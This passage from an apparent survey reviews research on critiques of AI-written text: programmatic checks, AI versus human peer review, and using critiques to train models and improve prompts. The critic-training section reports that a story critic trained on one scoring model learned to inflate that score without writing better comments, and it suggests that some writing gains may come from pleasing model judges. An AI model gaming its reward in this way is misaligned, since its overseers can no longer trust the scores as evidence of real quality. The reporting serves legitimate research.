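A sensible arrangement is to have programs check everything they can, then have a model check the rest. A program can check a requirement if two careful people would always reach the same answer by counting, calculating or comparing characters. Whoever writes the program should first run it on the reference and a few other good texts, because if any of them fail, the rule is probably wrong.

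The programs' findings can go straight to the reviser, with exact details such as "74 words, limit 60". It also makes sense to include them in the critic's prompt and tell the critic not to recheck those points, so that it can concentrate on whether the text is accurate, complete and well argued.

A program can usually accept a short answer that matches the reference exactly. If the answer doesn't match, a model should check whether it means the same thing as the reference before the answer is marked wrong. The FactForm grader similarly looked for more evidence only after an answer had failed to match.

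Huang, Qiu and Sala tested a version of this for choosing between two responses. Their programs judged every pair and sent the uncertain ones to a model. With a small open model, OLMo 2 7B, the combination was 5 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and 2.9 times as fast. For most small models, accuracy was highest when the programs sent the model 32 to 42% of the pairs. A much stronger model would probably gain less accuracy, but the programs could still save money.

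The programs should run again on the whole text after each revision, because following good advice can introduce new problems. If the reviser adds the dates and the cost to the pool summary, the new version may be more informative but four words over its limit.

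## Model-written and human feedback compared

Programs can count and match, but a model or a person has to judge everything else. A model can write a critique in minutes, often for less than a dollar, while an expert may take weeks to return one. Paying an expert makes sense only if experts find faults that models miss or raise fewer false alarms.

In most studies that compare model and human feedback, the critics read the candidate text, sometimes with a source or a set of guidelines, but have no reference text to compare it with. These studies can show how often each kind of critic is right, what it tends to notice and how well it judges the seriousness of a problem, but not which is better at comparing two texts. A critic also needs these abilities when it has a reference. A reference would probably help a model more than an expert, because an expert already knows what a good text of that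 kind contains. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the weakest judges gained most from references.

### Early tests on summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained their critic to help human readers. Its critiques helped people find ordinary mistakes, as well as flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even large models seemed to detect some poor answers without being able to explain in a critique what was wrong.

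Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). People inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they were reviewing someone else's work. Because the team knew where these bugs were, it could count how many each critic caught.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The trained critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

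However, CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. The team could make it write longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but included more imaginary ones. When contractors worked with CriticGPT, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. GPT-4 is long out of date, and it is easier to settle whether code has a bug than whether an essay has a weak argument. Even so, later studies with newer models also found that models catch many problems but are wrong more often than the best people.

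### Scientists rate criticisms one by one

The most detailed comparison comes from peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others after reading the same early version of each paper. The models could also read each paper's supplementary files and code, and search the web.

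Each scientist knew the paper's subfield and first judged whether a criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist rated the criticism's significance from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper. If the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

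| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 did clearly better than the top-rated person on the combined measure in the last column. The other two models were about level with that person, and all three models did clearly better than the lowest-rated person. But all three models were wrong more often than the top-rated person. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated person's.

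The percentages also don't show the difference in quantity. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and made 4.2 on average, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers and 259 from GPT-5.2. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will probably leave out the minor ones, which raises the share that are significant. The limit could easily have helped the models, though Kim and colleagues treat it as a handicap.

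Kim and colleagues' later tests, in which a model did the rating, give mixed evidence on whether allowing more criticisms lowers precision. GPT-5.4's precision stayed at about 94 to 95% when they raised the limit from five criticisms to 15. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71% in their system with a limit of five, but 58% in a different reviewing system with no limit, where it averaged 18.6 criticisms per paper.

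When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was, so the models' advantage in significance depends on the less reliable rating. The scientists also answered questions about each AI reviewer, so the comparison was not fully blind, and their opinions of AI could have influenced the results in either direction.

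### How much the reviews overlap

About 26% of the models' criticisms (plausibly anywhere from 16 to 35%) did not appear in any of the human reviews. These criticisms were nearly as likely to be correct as the ones people had also made (82% compared with 84%), but somewhat less likely to be highly significant (58% compared with 64%).

Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They had 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 and adjusted the results for its error rate. When the two criticisms came from different reviewers, they matched about 3% of the time if both reviewers were people, 5% if one was a person and the other a model, and 21% if both were models.

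Models from three different companies tend to flag the same problems. If all three flag a problem, that is weaker confirmation than three people flagging it independently. A second and third model also add fewer new points than additional people would.

Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. They made 59% of the human criticisms that received full marks, so an author who replaced a human panel with these three models would lose about two fifths of the best human comments. An author who replaced just one person with one model would lose little, since the model repeated about 27% of another reviewer's criticisms and a second person repeated about 26%.

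### What authors and editors think of the reviews

Authors and editors often prefer model-written reviews. The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for technical correctness and one for significance. It then drafted a review, criticized it and revised it. All the reviews were ready in under a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

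Authors and members of the reviewing committee rated AI and human reviews by scoring their agreement with nine statements from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six. Their biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). They were rated worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

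These opinions come from a small, self-selected group. The organizers received 5,834 responses, but only 2,009 concerned an AI review, so at most 9% of the AI reviews received a rating. The respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors rated the AI reviews more favorably than committee members did. This could mean that authors valued the detailed advice or that committee members were better at spotting its weaknesses.

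King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to give the model stronger human competition. They used 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a draft from start to finish and suggest improvements. In a survey with 74 responses, 88% of authors rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers, once with the guidelines given to the experts and once with a custom prompt and web search.

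GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in pairs without being told who had written them. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Claude's reviews won 87% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on which quality was being judged. King and Worthington also report that Claude cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the experts' rate.

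Three former journal editors compared 10 of the pairs without knowing that one review in each was AI-written, and they preferred the AI-written one in 26 of their 30 judgments (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The Wilson interval for this proportion is 70 to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the 30 judgments concern only 10 pairs, but the editors clearly tended to prefer Claude's reviews.

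Other comparisons have favoured human reviewers. Rajakumar, Sankaran, Ashok and colleagues (2026) studied 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and awareness of context. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and short of time, so they should have been easier to outperform than King and Worthington's well-paid experts. The conflicting results are therefore more likely to come from differences in the models, prompts or judging methods. Biswas and colleagues found that simply asking a model to review a paper did not produce a good review, so they built a system with several stages.

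Authors also preferred human reviews in *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (2026). They received one AI review of their manuscript alongside the human reviews, usually three. They rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, according to *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). Two of the researchers had founded the company that produced the AI reviews, so bias toward its product can't explain the result. But authors were comparing one AI review with the combined work of several people, which gave the human reviews an advantage.

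### Preferring a review and checking that it is right

A detailed, readable review can still be wrong. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured both how good reviews seemed and whether their verdicts matched the journal's final decision. They used 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. Two people rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide which were AI-written, and two editors then scored them.

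The AI reviews scored an average of 13.2 out of 14 for quality, and the human reviews 11.4. But the AI reviews matched the journal's decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, while the majority of human reviewers matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The journal's decision is also an imperfect test of who was right. Editors normally read the human reviews before they decide, which favors the human reviewers. All the rejected manuscripts were eventually published, so a rejection may have meant that a paper did not suit this journal.

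Planted errors provide a more direct test. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles from leading journals, then review them again with one serious flaw added to each article's methods or statistics. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, though the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%.

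Some of these harsh verdicts may have been fair, since published articles can have real faults. No human reviewers took the same test, so we can't tell whether people would have found more of the planted flaws. The test does show that a model's overall verdict can depend more on the model than on the paper. Some older models were far too lenient instead. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations on 300 manuscripts about eye medicine. Human reviewers rejected 73% of them, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini each rejected 2%. A review's individual complaints are easier to check than its verdict, and more useful to someone revising the text.

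King and Worthington's main result also depends on a model as the judge. They chose GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, to avoid using a judge closely related to Claude. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make the same criticisms far more often than people do. GPT-5.5 may have rated Claude's reviews highly partly because they contained the criticisms it would have made.

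King and Worthington tested whether the judge favored the AI's writing style by having the human reviews rewritten in that style, and Claude's reviews still won. This shows that wording was not the main reason, but rewriting does not change which points a review makes. The judge also made its overall choice from the two reviews alone at first, so it could not check their complaints against the paper. When it later received the full manuscript, it still chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Even a judge that has the evidence can still overlook an error, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often preferred a revision that had left a known error in place.

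The editors' judgments are less open to the charge that models favor one another, but they have other weaknesses. Li points out that the editors did not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they could not fully assess a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays a similar concern that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Such an editor can easily see that a review is thorough and constructive, but may not notice that its central objection is mistaken.

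The count of incorrect claims is the best evidence that Claude's reviews were also accurate. It appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that the top-rated human reviewers were correct more often than any model. But the two studies used different models, papers and definitions of a mistake. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, while Kim and colleagues had scientists judge whether the main point of each criticism was right. The human reviewers also differed, since Kim and colleagues compared the models with the best of up to three reviewers for each paper. Researchers would need to apply both methods to the same reviews to settle whether Claude Opus 4.8 is now more accurate than a good human reviewer.

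### Whether feedback helps people write better

None of these ratings shows that a paper improved. King and Worthington did not measure what authors did with the reviews. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews under the usual rules, which require authors to answer every point. A long list of minor complaints takes authors much more time when they can't ignore it.

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 education studies with a total of 4,813 students. Students who received AI feedback performed 0.25 standard deviations better on average than those who received human feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.60).

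The studies are compatible with AI feedback being slightly worse than human feedback, about the same or considerably better, so they don't show that the two are equally good. With an effect of 0.25, a typical student with AI feedback would do better than about 60% of students with human feedback. This figure would be 46% at the lower end of the interval and 73% at the upper end.

To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but this one extends to 0.60. Its lower end is above −0.2, which is some evidence that AI feedback is not much worse on average.

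That average covers different subjects, models and teachers, so the effect in any one class could be quite different. The human feedback also varied in quality, and feedback from a tired teacher with 30 essays to mark is easier for a model to match than feedback from an expert with one.

A very small study shows how easily a real difference can go unnoticed. In *Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson, 2026), two medical students assessed 12 medical trials using a standard checklist, once with GPT-4o's help and once without, a month apart. GPT-4o also assessed the trials by itself. Two doctors graded all the assessments without knowing how each had been written.

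No two of these conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But a simple comparison based on 12 articles would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for an educational method. The students reported that GPT-4o saved time and helped them notice the trials' limitations. With only two students and an old model, the study can't show whether the help made their work better or worse.

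Larger trials have compared AI feedback with no feedback. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo trial, secondary students who received the model's comments improved their texts by 0.19 standard deviations more than those who revised without feedback. This is a small gain, from a model that is very weak by current standards. The figure measures improvement in the revised text, not how well the students wrote afterwards.

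In 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a much larger trial with experienced writers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A system of several models advised reviewers on how to improve more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews. The advice addressed vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. The 27% of reviewers who chose to update their reviews added 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative.

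Because selection was random, the advice probably caused these changes. But more informative reviews are not necessarily more accurate, and this trial did not include advice from people. To compare model and human feedback directly, a trial would randomly assign writers to receive feedback from a model, feedback from an expert, or no feedback. Graders would then mark both the revised text and a new text the writers produced later without help.

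### What each side catches

Models are particularly good at slow, careful checking. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study most often praised them for finding problems with statistics and methods, such as a missing test on separate data. They also praised the models for reading a paper's code and finding contradictions between its sections. In one case, GPT-5.2 found that a paper's main equation did not match its algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and said that reading the code would take too much time to do regularly.

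The same strength should help when checking a text against a reference, because comparing two texts claim by claim is also slow and repetitive. However, models still missed some omissions in the radiology tests.

People are better at knowing what is normal in a field. The most common complaint about the models, with 54 comments, was that they objected to accepted practice. For example, GPT-5.2 correctly noted that some of the material needed to reproduce a particle physics paper's analysis was unpublished, and criticized the paper for this. The expert replied that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep this material internally and are not expected to publish it.

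Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Authors and reviewers at AAAI-26 had a similar complaint about minor issues. RadMatch also matched findings more reliably than it rated their severity. Models seem better at finding a difference than at judging how much it matters.

A reference could help with this. If the critic of the physics paper had been given a few respected papers from the same laboratory, it might have detected that they also omit this material. Kim and colleagues did not test this. One reference might not be enough, because the critic could not tell whether an omission was normal or peculiar to that reference.

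Model-written feedback also sometimes lists something as missing when it is in the text. The scientists pointed out this error in 37 comments. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models losing track of details in long papers with many files. It is worth having someone search the whole text for the supposedly missing material before a reviser acts on such a criticism.

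### Combining people and models

Model and human feedback have different strengths, which suggests using both, and the committee members at AAAI-26 mostly agreed. When asked about particular AI reviews, 47% said the review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. However, only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

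In one of the two main ways to divide the work, the model writes a critique and a person removes the false complaints and adds what is missing. The best evidence for this approach comes from CriticGPT. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. The approach suits reference-based critiques because a person can quickly check a complaint that quotes both the generated text and the reference.

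In the second, the person writes the critique and the model comments on it, as at ICLR. The model can flag vague criticisms or point to a passage that answers an objection. The critique is then based mainly on the person's knowledge of the field, but it takes more of their time.

In the first arrangement, someone who starts with a model's list may concentrate on checking it and never look for anything else, a risk that the second arrangement mostly avoids. The final critique would then lack the criticisms that only people tend to make, which were numerous in Kim and colleagues' study. To reduce this risk, the person could read the text and note the most serious problems before opening the model's critique. For routine texts this may not be worth the time, and the person could instead check only the complaints that would lead to major changes.

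## Using critiques to train models and improve prompts

A critique normally improves one text. Developers can also use critiques to train the model that wrote the text or improve its prompt, so that later texts have fewer of the same faults. This is harder than fixing a single text, because the model has to write better without a critique to work from.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to write each token. A common training method, GRPO, uses only a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts a problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, every token in those two gets a signal of about +1.73, and every token in the other six gets about −0.58. A wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one bad one, but GRPO discourages all ten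 equally. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Turning a critique into a signal for each token

A critique can identify the bad step, and self-distillation turns that information into a separate signal for each token. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model. In self-distillation, it learns to imitate its own behavior when its prompt contains extra information, such as a critique:

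1. The model answers a question.
2. A critic writes a critique of the answer.
3. The same model, now with the critique in its prompt, goes through the original answer and gives a probability for each token. It does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the critique toward those it gives with it.

The signal for a token is

log p(token given question, critique and earlier tokens) − log p(token given question and earlier tokens).

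Suppose the model writes that the council voted to close the pool "for good", and the critique points out that the pool will reopen in September. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.60 without the critique and 0.06 with it. The training signal for "good" is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.30, so training makes the word much less likely. The probability of the correct word "pool" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, a signal of about +0.18, so training makes it slightly more likely. In practice, training usually compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so it can also raise the probability of "repairs", which the model did not write.

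### A critique or the reference itself

The extra information could also be the reference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested whether a reference or a critique works better. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on 282 hard mathematics problems in three ways: with GRPO, with self-distillation from a reference solution, and with self-distillation from a critique.

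The critic was a larger model, QwQ-32B, which saw the reference solution and the small model's answer. It had to copy the correct steps, replace the first wrong step with a right one in the same notation, and continue to the final answer, so the critique was more like a corrected copy of the answer than a list of faults. The prompt described the reference as an answer key, so the critic was supposed to accept any valid method that reached the same answer.

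Each trained model then attempted 30 new problems 12 times:

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Critique that corrects the model's own steps | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The reference did worse because it penalized correct steps that were worded differently. If the model writes "let x be the number of adults" and the reference has "let a be the number of adults", the model predicts "a" once the reference is in its prompt, so the signal for "x" is negative even though "x" is correct. In one fully correct answer that Kara and Ersoy plotted, the reference gave negative signals almost throughout, while the critique gave positive ones. In an answer with an error, the critique's negative signals were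 concentrated just after the error, while the reference's were spread over the whole answer. The FRANK critic made a similar mistake with true sentences that were missing from its reference.

The critique's wording also mattered, because models tend to repeat text that is already in their prompt. When the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, nearly all the signals became positive, so training would have reinforced the error. When the critique described a step as correct without repeating it, the signals for that step became negative. A critique used for training should therefore repeat correct steps without quoting errors, but one used for repair can quote the faulty words to help the reviser find them. This evidence comes from a handful of plotted answers, which illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it occurs.

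The accuracy results are also less certain than they look. The averages correspond to 129, 110 and 71 right answers out of 360, but these come from repeated attempts at only 30 problems, so they are not independent. Each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points in the last two columns, so the critique's lead over the reference in the last column is a difference of one problem.

Kara and Ersoy also saved each model at several points during training and reported the best result for each measure on the same 30 problems. This favors whichever method got a lucky result, and the figures in one row can come from different versions of the model. By the end of training, both kinds of self-distillation led GRPO by only about 8 points in average accuracy.

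*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, explains why small tests like this are fragile. Two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points on a mathematics competition with 30 questions. Even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, the family that Kara and Ersoy used, so the result needs repeating on other models. The critique method also takes more computation, because the critic has to write a new critique for every answer, while developers can reuse a reference.

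### Other evidence on what to show the model

A later study supports the explanation, though not the exact scores. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) used critiques from unrelated problems as a control, to check that any effect came from the critique's content. When people had marked the first error in a solution, a critique of that solution changed the model's probabilities at the marked step, but the reference did not single out that step. The critique also made the model more likely to use phrases that begin a correction. The model's own critiques produced most of the improvement over GRPO that better-informed critiques did, so a larger critic may not always be necessary.

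Another way to avoid penalizing harmless differences is to show less of the reference. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced full solutions, averaging 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens. A hint named a useful method, described how to approach the problem, or gave only the type of problem. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, the same size as Kara and Ersoy's, did best with the full solution.

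These gains are small, and Tian and colleagues also chose the best saved version of the model for each test. But when they repeated the training with different random seeds, two of the three kinds of hint still gave the larger models an average advantage. They did not test critiques, so it is unclear whether a short hint would do as well as a critique that takes far more work to produce.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training a model to recover from its mistakes. A critic with the reference answer lists the errors in each paragraph of the model's solution. The method cuts the solution off after the last paragraph with an error, adds the critic's feedback, and has the model continue from there. The training text leaves out the feedback, so the model learns to correct its own mistakes even when nobody points them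 out.

### Using the reference to choose between answers

Most writing has no final answer to check, so a right-or-wrong reward is not available. Shi and colleagues, whose judges chose better between two responses when they had a reference, also used such judges to train two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They paid about $40 for a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to write references for 60,000 instructions, and trained in two stages:

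1. The model learned to imitate the references.
2. It then wrote five new answers to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs, with the reference in the prompt. Training made the answer with the best record more likely and the one with the worst record less likely.

To see what the reference added, Shi and colleagues repeated the second stage, called preference training, with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers. These included ROUGE, which counts shared words, BERTScore, which compares meanings, and ArmoRM, a model that other researchers had trained to predict which answers people prefer.

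On both tests in the table, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4's, and higher scores are better.

| How the training chose between answers | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
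| Model as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Model as judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Having the model judge its own answers without a reference added 11.6 to 16.3 points, which was most of the second stage's gain. Giving the judge a reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The judge with a reference did about as well as ArmoRM or slightly better, so references can apparently replace the large collection of preference ratings needed to train a model like ArmoRM.

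References from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, also helped Llama 3, raising its AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points but its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. References helped both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 substantially with programming and mathematics, but helped Qwen2.5 less with creative tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use well when a task is open-ended.

The judge in this experiment gave only a verdict on each pair, so the results show that a reference is useful in training, but not that a written critique would be.

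### Learning from a second attempt

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on written feedback from a much larger critic model, Qwen3 235B. Llama 3.1 8B answered, received feedback and answered again.

Rewarding both answers taught the model to use feedback when it had some, but its first answers were generally little better than after ordinary training. Song and colleagues therefore tried two methods of improving the first answer.

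One method trains the model to give its revised answer straight away. It compares the revision's reward with the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts are right, a right revision gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Comparing revisions with one another would waste good feedback whenever every revision in a group was right, because the model would learn nothing from that group. If 90% of revisions are right, this happens in 43% of groups of eight.

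The other method trains the model with the usual rewards and also trains it to predict the critique of its answer. The critique describes what went wrong, so the model can learn even from a problem it never solves.

This table gives the quality of first answers, with no feedback available:

| Task | Untrained | Reward only (GRPO) | Trained on revised answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
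| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Stories (LitBench), out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench), out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest on the puzzles and on LitBench, where the training and test tasks were very similar. They were much smaller on MATH500, where the model had trained on different problems, and on WritingBench, which covers other kinds of writing as well as stories. A language model scored the writing, so some of those gains may come from learning what such judges rate highly.

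The content of the feedback mattered too. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a single sentence on whether the previous answer was correct, the model trained on revised answers did worse on logic puzzles and mathematics than with full feedback. The full feedback therefore contained useful information beyond whether the answer was correct, but the comparison doesn't show how accurate feedback has to be.

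### Training the critic

Critics can also improve with training. The main difficulty is deciding what to reward, because there is no simple test of a good critique. Two studies of feedback on stories, in which the critics had only the story and no reference, show what can go wrong.

In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) first measured how well untrained critics did. They took 326 short stories and made three damaged copies of each by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models commented on the stories, and people rated 1,920 of the comments from 0 to 1.

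GPT-4 averaged 0.94 for comments that were specific to the story and 0.83 for suggestions that would improve it. It averaged 0.76 for addressing the story's biggest problem and only 0.59 for suggestions that would undo the deliberate damage. The models had more trouble with missing and misplaced sentences than with the damage from translation. Asking a model to find the one problem in the story worked worse than asking for a list, perhaps because a list gives it more chances to include the main problem. These models are old, but the newer models that critique scientific papers had a similar weakness.

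In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) tried to correct this. They trained three small scoring models on the ratings from Rashkin and colleagues. One scores whether a comment addresses the biggest problem (priority), one whether it is specific to the story (specificity), and one whether following it would improve the story (actionability). They then had a critic based on Gemma 2 9B write eight sets of comments on each story, and used GRPO to reward the sets with the highest average score.

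Five people with experience of writing or editing rated 600 sets of comments from 1 to 5:

| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

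Training helped, and the small critic beat a larger commercial model. But the critic trained on actionability alone did best on every measure, even priority, probably because the scoring model for priority was poor. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.54, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity.

The danger is clearer with a critic trained on priority alone, which learned to get higher scores from the scoring model without writing better comments. On the stories from Rashkin and colleagues, its average priority score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, close to the maximum. Yet a panel of three larger language models ranked its comments last among those from eight versions of the critic, including the untrained one. The panel also ranked them last on one of the two other story collections.

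Stahl and colleagues also did not score whether comments were true. They point out that people gave few of the trained critic's comments the lowest ratings, but a false comment can still seem constructive, especially to someone who doesn't check it against the story. An accuracy score would be even more important for a critic that compares facts with a reference.

Another option is to reward a critic when the revised text is better. Stahl and colleagues describe earlier systems that did this, which needed either records of real revisions or a model that imitated a student. This reward better matches the purpose of a critique, but it also depends on the reviser and needs a reliable judge of the revised text.

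Self-distillation can also train a judge. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), each training example includes a written explanation of why one answer is better. The judge learns to reason as it would with that explanation in its prompt, including when it chooses criteria. A reward for the verdict alone would not show it which criteria were useful.

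### Improving the prompt

Many developers use a commercial model whose weights they can't change, but they can still change its prompt. A simple method has three steps:

1. A model criticizes an answer, often by comparing it with the correct one.
2. It explains how the prompt should change to prevent the fault.
3. It rewrites the prompt.

TextGrad, a system published in *Nature* in 2025, treats this as a version of gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces these numbers with written feedback, which it passes back from the answer to the prompt. GEPA, another method from 2025, has a model read records of successful and failed attempts and propose new prompts. It keeps a varied pool of prompts, including some that do best on only a few examples, so that it doesn't lose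 good ideas by settling on one prompt too early.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the comparison with gradients explains why such methods work. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, but did not test GEPA.

Replacing the correct answers with wrong ones did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks, although wrong answers should have led to worse prompts if feedback worked like a gradient. The prompts also did not overfit the practice questions after ten passes, as a neural network's weights often would. Going straight from the evaluation to a new prompt usually worked about as well as going through each step of the supposed gradient.

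The feedback still led to better prompts on the puzzles and the arithmetic than simply asking the model to improve the prompt. Melcer and colleagues think it mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping an answer short enough to finish. A wrong answer key can teach these habits as well as a correct one.

The study could easily have missed small effects. Each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop in accuracy for the simplest version of the method, but only a 12% chance for the version that tested several prompts and kept the best. The results also come from one model and three tasks with definite answers. Wrong references could do more harm in writing tasks, where facts or stylistic habits from them might end up in the prompt.

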